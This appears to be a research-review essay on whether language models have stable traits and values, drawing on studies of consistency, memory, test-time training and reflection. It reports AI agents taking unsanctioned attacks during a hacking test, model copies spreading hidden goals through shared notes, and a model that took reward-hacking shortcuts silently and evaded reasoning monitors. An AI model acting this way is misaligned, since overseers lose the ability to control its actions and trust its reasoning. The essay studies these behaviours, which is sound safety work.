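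A second experiment avoids this problem. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but most ways of giving the instruction had no clear effect on how often they gave in to a user who disagreed. None of the models was a reasoning model. In one of the largest, Qwen3 235B, the links between traits and behaviour matched the human pattern 82% of the time.

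Stated beliefs can predict behaviour much better than stated traits do. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the other available answers did together. A model can use the same data to state how likely a patient is to have kidney disease as it will use to decide on a test. But when asked whether it is agreeable, it has no record of its past behaviour to consult and may just describe how an assistant is supposed to be.

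A model could also judge an act harmful and still do it, so a harmful act alone doesn't show whether the model recognised the harm. In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that testers had disabled some safety filters. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines why one model, Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned attack.

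A model might do something during a long task that it calls harmful when asked separately. It may never consider the harm during the task, whereas a direct question brings it up. Or it may consider the harm but give more weight to finishing the task. Asking the model for a moral judgment just before it acts would help to tell these explanations apart. If it then held back, the first would be more likely.

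### One result that supports both sides

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a model's behaviour depends on the model and how much on its instructions. Models answer everyday questions without knowing the criteria, and other models judge which of two answers better fits a written set of values, such as kindness. Judgments count for more when they come from models that score well themselves. The researchers tested five models, each with five system prompts: a neutral one and four that asked for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. The prompt explained 79% of the variance in the 25 scores and the model 21%.

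A short prompt mattered almost four times as much as which company had trained the model, but the models still differed even when prompted to be someone else. The relative importance of prompts and models depends on how different the prompts are from each other. If the effects of the prompts have a standard deviation of 2 and those of the models a standard deviation of 1, the variances are 4 and 1, so the prompts explain 80% of the total. If the prompts were half as different from each other, both variances would be 1 and the prompts would explain only 50%, although the models would be the same.

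The two shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for differences in how models react to the same prompt. If the 21% includes such differences, part of it does not reflect a tendency that persists across prompts.

### Why the results conflict

**Capability** has opposite effects in different studies. More capable models were more consistent in Smolin and Wilder's tasks, but of the models Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its preferences between writing tasks the most and Llama 3.1 8B the least. These results are compatible. A more capable model is better at recognising that a bet and a probability threshold call for the same decision, and that a Reddit post and a news article call for different writing. Capability should therefore make a model more consistent when two requests are equivalent, and more variable when the context seems to give a reason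 for a different answer.

The type of question matters because some answers have firmer support than others. A patient's test results limit what a competent model can say about their kidneys, but no similar evidence determines which country has better vibes. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, pass rates for models without reasoning averaged 68% on outcomes about life and species, 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreement in their training text, as the calculations about conflicting examples would predict.

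Forced choice exaggerates small changes in a model's values. A model that always chooses the outcome it values more will pick one valued at 1.00 over one valued at 0.95 every time, but raising the second value by 0.1 reverses every choice. Smolin and Wilder's formula allows for some randomness in each answer, while Ajayi and colleagues count any dip as a failure.

System prompts can change which character a model plays, so a study that varies them partly measures that change rather than whether one character's tendencies hold across situations. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, told eight models that they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Even so, these identities had little effect on the models' basic beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive.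 They changed more answers on a broader survey of positions about knowledge, morality and society, where the accountant who helps clients evade taxes had the largest effect.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued about the consistency of human traits since Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Mischel reviewed attempts to use personality measures to predict what people do in particular situations. He found that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, which leaves more than 90% of the variance unexplained. In an earlier study, Hartshorne and May had given thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat. Cheating on one test correlated with cheating on another at only about 0.23 on average.

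The philosopher John Doris concluded in *Lack of Character* (2002) that most people lack broad traits such as honesty or compassion and have narrow ones tied to particular situations. Philosophers call this view situationism. In an experiment that supports it, students at a theological seminary passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. On this view, a model that is careful with files but careless with medicines would have a narrow disposition, as many people do.

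Defenders of traits reply that a single act is poor evidence but an average of many is good evidence. If behaviour in two single situations has a correlation of *r*, the correlation between two averages of *k* situations each is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If single tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, the formula gives a correlation of 0.73 between two averages of nine tests each. Models' answers may also be more consistent on average than individually. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that answers on subjective matters varied between repeated queries but stayed around a stable centre. Averaging doesn't help someone who has to rely on a model's next action, though, because a model that is careful on average can still destroy data with one careless deletion.

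By Mischel's standard, the models in EigenBench don't look unusually inconsistent, since a 21% share of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. However, Chang and colleagues' scores average over many questions, which makes behaviour look more consistent, while their system prompts probably affect behaviour more than most everyday situations do, which makes it look less consistent. Studies of people also usually have hundreds of participants, whereas a single exception can change the order of five or six models.

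Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that variation between situations can be part of someone's personality. One child may become aggressive when an adult warns them but not when a peer teases them, and a second child may do the reverse. If each child's pattern persists over time, it is a stable fact about that child, even though neither is aggressive in every situation.

The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found don't yet show such patterns in individual models. All five models moved towards the Global South in vlog scripts, which suggests that they share similar associations with the vlog format. Grok 4, which was bold only in the drone simulation, is a better candidate for such a pattern. Testing it on other navigation, medical and financial tasks would show whether the pattern lasts or is peculiar to that simulation.

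## What memory and reflection add when a model has them

If training could fully replace memory and reflection, a model that gained either should respond much as before. But a new fact can change what a model does without changing its dispositions, just as a doctor who reads that a drug damages the liver will prescribe it less often without becoming more careful. A test therefore has to check whether memory or reflection also changes how a model responds to the same facts.

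### Notes that outlast a conversation

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that new beliefs can change an agent's values in practice. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an AI agent might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems and store that conclusion. Its commitment to helping and not harming people would then apply to many more cases. Developers would find it hard to block only this kind of learning, because an agent that can store useful conclusions, such as where to file a report, can store these too.

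If the agent stores its conclusion as a note, deleting the note brings back the old behaviour. One could say that the agent always tended to help anything it considered a person, and that the note only changed what it considered a person. The essay also covers agents that finetune on their own experience. Finetuning changes the agent's weights, and the disposition itself may change with them.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers what could happen if many copies of a model share notes. Most copies may only want to do well on their current task. But one might adopt an ambitious long-term goal by chance, because its task is very ambitious, or because it has covered up one mistake and now has to cover up more. Unlike the copies that care only about their current task, that copy has a reason to recruit others through memory files, chat channels or shared code, so a tendency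 that was rare after training could become common.

Whether the tendency spreads depends on how many other copies pick it up from each affected copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of copies develop the tendency on their own and that every affected copy leaves a note. In each round, every new copy reads any notes left by five random copies from the previous round.

| Chance that one such note wins over its reader | Share of copies affected in the long run |
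|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 69% |

At 20%, each affected copy wins over about one other, and above that level the tendency can sustain itself.

The main reply is that fixed weights keep this chance low. The weights that make most copies behave well also determine how a copy reacts to a note in favor of deceiving its developers. If a harmful goal were simple enough to emerge from notes, it would probably have emerged in training too. Notes with quick benefits should also spread faster than notes that serve a long-term plan.

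This reply is convincing for goals that training has made the model strongly resist, but less so for small changes that look like ordinary advice, such as a note that backups are slow and usually unnecessary. Copying could make such advice more persuasive, since Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that repetition can make models prefer a claim from a less credible source. The reply also doesn't cover memories stored as changed weights or as internal activations that people can't easily read.

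Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, but cites one real case in which it thinks an odd trait spread. For a while, xAI's model Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. This suggests that a trait can become temporarily common after training. But this is a single episode, so the effect of earlier posts can't be separated from that of Grok's weights or instructions, and it didn't involve a long-term plan. In earlier anecdotes, a character called Nova claimed in ChatGPT conversations to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people suspected that ChatGPT's memory function contributed, but *LLM AGI will have memory* treats these reports as noisy evidence.

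Redwood Research proposes a more direct test, in which testers control a small, perhaps random, share of an AI system's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere in the system. To study caution, one could take copies of a model with identical weights, give some a shared store of notes and others none, and after weeks of work compare how often they check before taking irreversible actions.

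### Changing the weights during use

A model could also keep training while it works. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested this by updating models with a gradient step after each chunk of a document, with only about the last 2,000 tokens in context. On books, this lowered Qwen3-4B's loss by 8%, meaning it predicted the rest of the text better.

Gradient steps on a document did not make Qwen3-4B better at recalling it. On a test of details from a document of about 4,000 tokens, the model scored 84% with the whole document in its context and 32% with only the last part. After gradient steps on the whole document, it scored 31%. Saka concludes that the updates taught the model the document's style and vocabulary but not its content. The models had not been trained to use such updates, and Saka cites other work that reports better retrieval in models that had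 been.

In another experiment, the models had to learn a hidden rule about sets of three whole numbers. A program first looked for the rule by asking yes-or-no questions, choosing the ones that would best separate the 24 possible rules. Saka then tried two ways of putting the rule into the weights:

- **As text.** The model took gradient steps on a sentence stating the rule, 20 times over.
- **As behaviour.** The model judged new cases with the rule in its prompt. Training then made it give the same judgments without the rule.

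The table shows how well the models distinguished new cases that fitted the rule from cases that didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Method | Rule in the prompt | Rule only in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Behaviour | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Behaviour | 0.88 | 0.88 |

After training on the text, the model could recite the rule perfectly but couldn't apply it. The experiment leaves open whether training can instil usable conclusions as well as habits, because the two methods differed in more than form. The text method repeated one sentence, while the behaviour method used many different cases of exactly the kind that appeared in the test. Saka also tried adding the program's questions and answers to the text, but this didn't help, though the program needed only about 5 to 10 questions per rule. A fairer comparison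 would put the rule into thousands of varied documents, which worked much better than paraphrases in *Believe It or Not*.

The behaviour method does show that training can do one thing memory does, which is to preserve a conclusion after the reasons for it are gone. But the rule came from the program's questions, and the training examples came from the model's judgments with the rule in its prompt. Training on those judgments also reproduced their mistakes. In a smaller set of 20 games, Qwen3-8B scored 0.86 after training on its own judgments and 0.97 after training on correct ones.

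### Reflection as a search for answers that fit together

In Saka's experiment, the program learned about the rule from the answers to its questions. A model might also improve by comparing its own answers with each other. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of how this could work. They consider a set of questions with one answer to each, and define the coherence of the answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as

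$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

where *P* is the probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer when it has the earlier answers as examples. Coherence is high when each answer is easy to predict from the others.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with all four combinations equally common at 17.5%. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin, so someone who answers separately for each food would not choose mayonnaise for either. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

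Trying every combination of answers would take far too long, so the procedure starts from any set of answers and repeats two steps:

1. Pick one question.
2. Draw a new answer to it from the model, with the current answers to all the other questions as examples.

Repeating this procedure many times tends to produce coherent sets of answers. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other's, is the same procedure with only two questions. They also present it as a model of reflection and link it to reflective equilibrium. In this procedure, an answer can change because it conflicts with the other answers, which gradient descent on fixed targets doesn't allow.

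The theory explains why coherence could help with accuracy. Suppose the correct answers to *N* randomly chosen questions are known. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those questions differs from accuracy on the whole set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 15 percentage points if the coherence is −20, and 32 points if it is −100. So the more coherent a set of answers is, the less its fit to the known cases can exceed its fit to the others.

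According to a second theorem, taking the probabilities from the model closest to the process that generates the true answers maximizes a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases. Qiu and colleagues take that model to be a pretrained one in practice. They point out that another method could still do better in typical cases, and they haven't compared their method directly with the alternatives.

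They tried the procedure on Llama 3.2 1B with sets of 100 school maths problems. In the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. On problems not used in the procedure, it rose from about 30% to 40%. Since nobody gave the model any correct answers, training must already have supplied what it needed, but the model didn't use it when it answered each problem separately. Some of what it needed may have been knowledge of how to answer rather than of mathematics. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on these problems with a different prompt, so a better prompt might have produced much of the gain.

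In early runs, the procedure sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers independently of the current ones. Accuracy also tended to peak about halfway through and then decline.

As with reflective equilibrium, the result could be coherent but false. Qiu and colleagues reply that a conspiracy theory, for instance, contradicts much of what a pretrained model has learned, so the model would give it a low probability. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the best set of answers. Krestnikov's experiments give a reason for doubt, because small models usually didn't prefer correct solutions to consistently wrong ones. If pretraining leaves a falsehood as probable as the truth, searching for coherence provides no basis for rejecting it.

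### A penalty that changed the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can look like reflection that controls what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports evidence about whether it does, from a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

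Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in a count of words, so it overstates the decline in open shortcuts, the ones the model mentions. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned about 89 and taken 11 silently. At the end there would be 126, and the model would have mentioned about 80 and taken 46 silently. Open shortcuts would then have fallen by only 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

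In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can reward shortcuts even without the penalty.

The result shows that training can change what a model writes about a tendency without removing the tendency. The model could take at least some shortcuts without describing them. It may still have reasoned about them in words that Google's analysis didn't detect, so the lack of any mention of hacking doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part.

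Other evidence suggests that written reasoning matters more for difficult tasks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's report, thezvi writes that the model can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but that it does worse on hard tasks when it does so. A model can hard-code the expected answer to a test with little thought, but it may need to write down the steps of a long plan. Reasoning can also affect a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability estimates depend on the reasoning that precedes them.

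A model's stated reason for holding back may not be what stopped it. In a case thezvi quotes, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that it must not hijack a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI. Researchers could test whether this thought prevented the hijack by deleting it from the reasoning, letting the model continue, and checking whether it still refrained. Google avoids training on its monitors' verdicts on reasoning, to keep the reasoning useful for detecting misbehaviour.

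### Which jobs training leaves undone

Training can preserve the result of an experience or a piece of reasoning, as it did with the hidden rule, but it does not give a model a record of its own history. Suppose a user tells a model on Monday that a disk has a backup, the model wipes the disk, and the backup turns out not to exist. On Tuesday the user says the same about another disk. A model that relies only on its training will be as cautious as it was on Monday, whereas a note about the first disk would give it a reason to check this user's claim. Training on many such conversations could make the model more careful about everyone's assurances, but a few gradient steps on Monday's conversation might not let it recall what this user said, judging by Saka's results.

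Within a conversation, a model can also reject a commitment because there is a good reason to, which training doesn't do. The revision is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves it or developers train on it. If they train on it, gradient descent will store the revision whether the reason for it was good or bad, so someone has to check the reasoning first.
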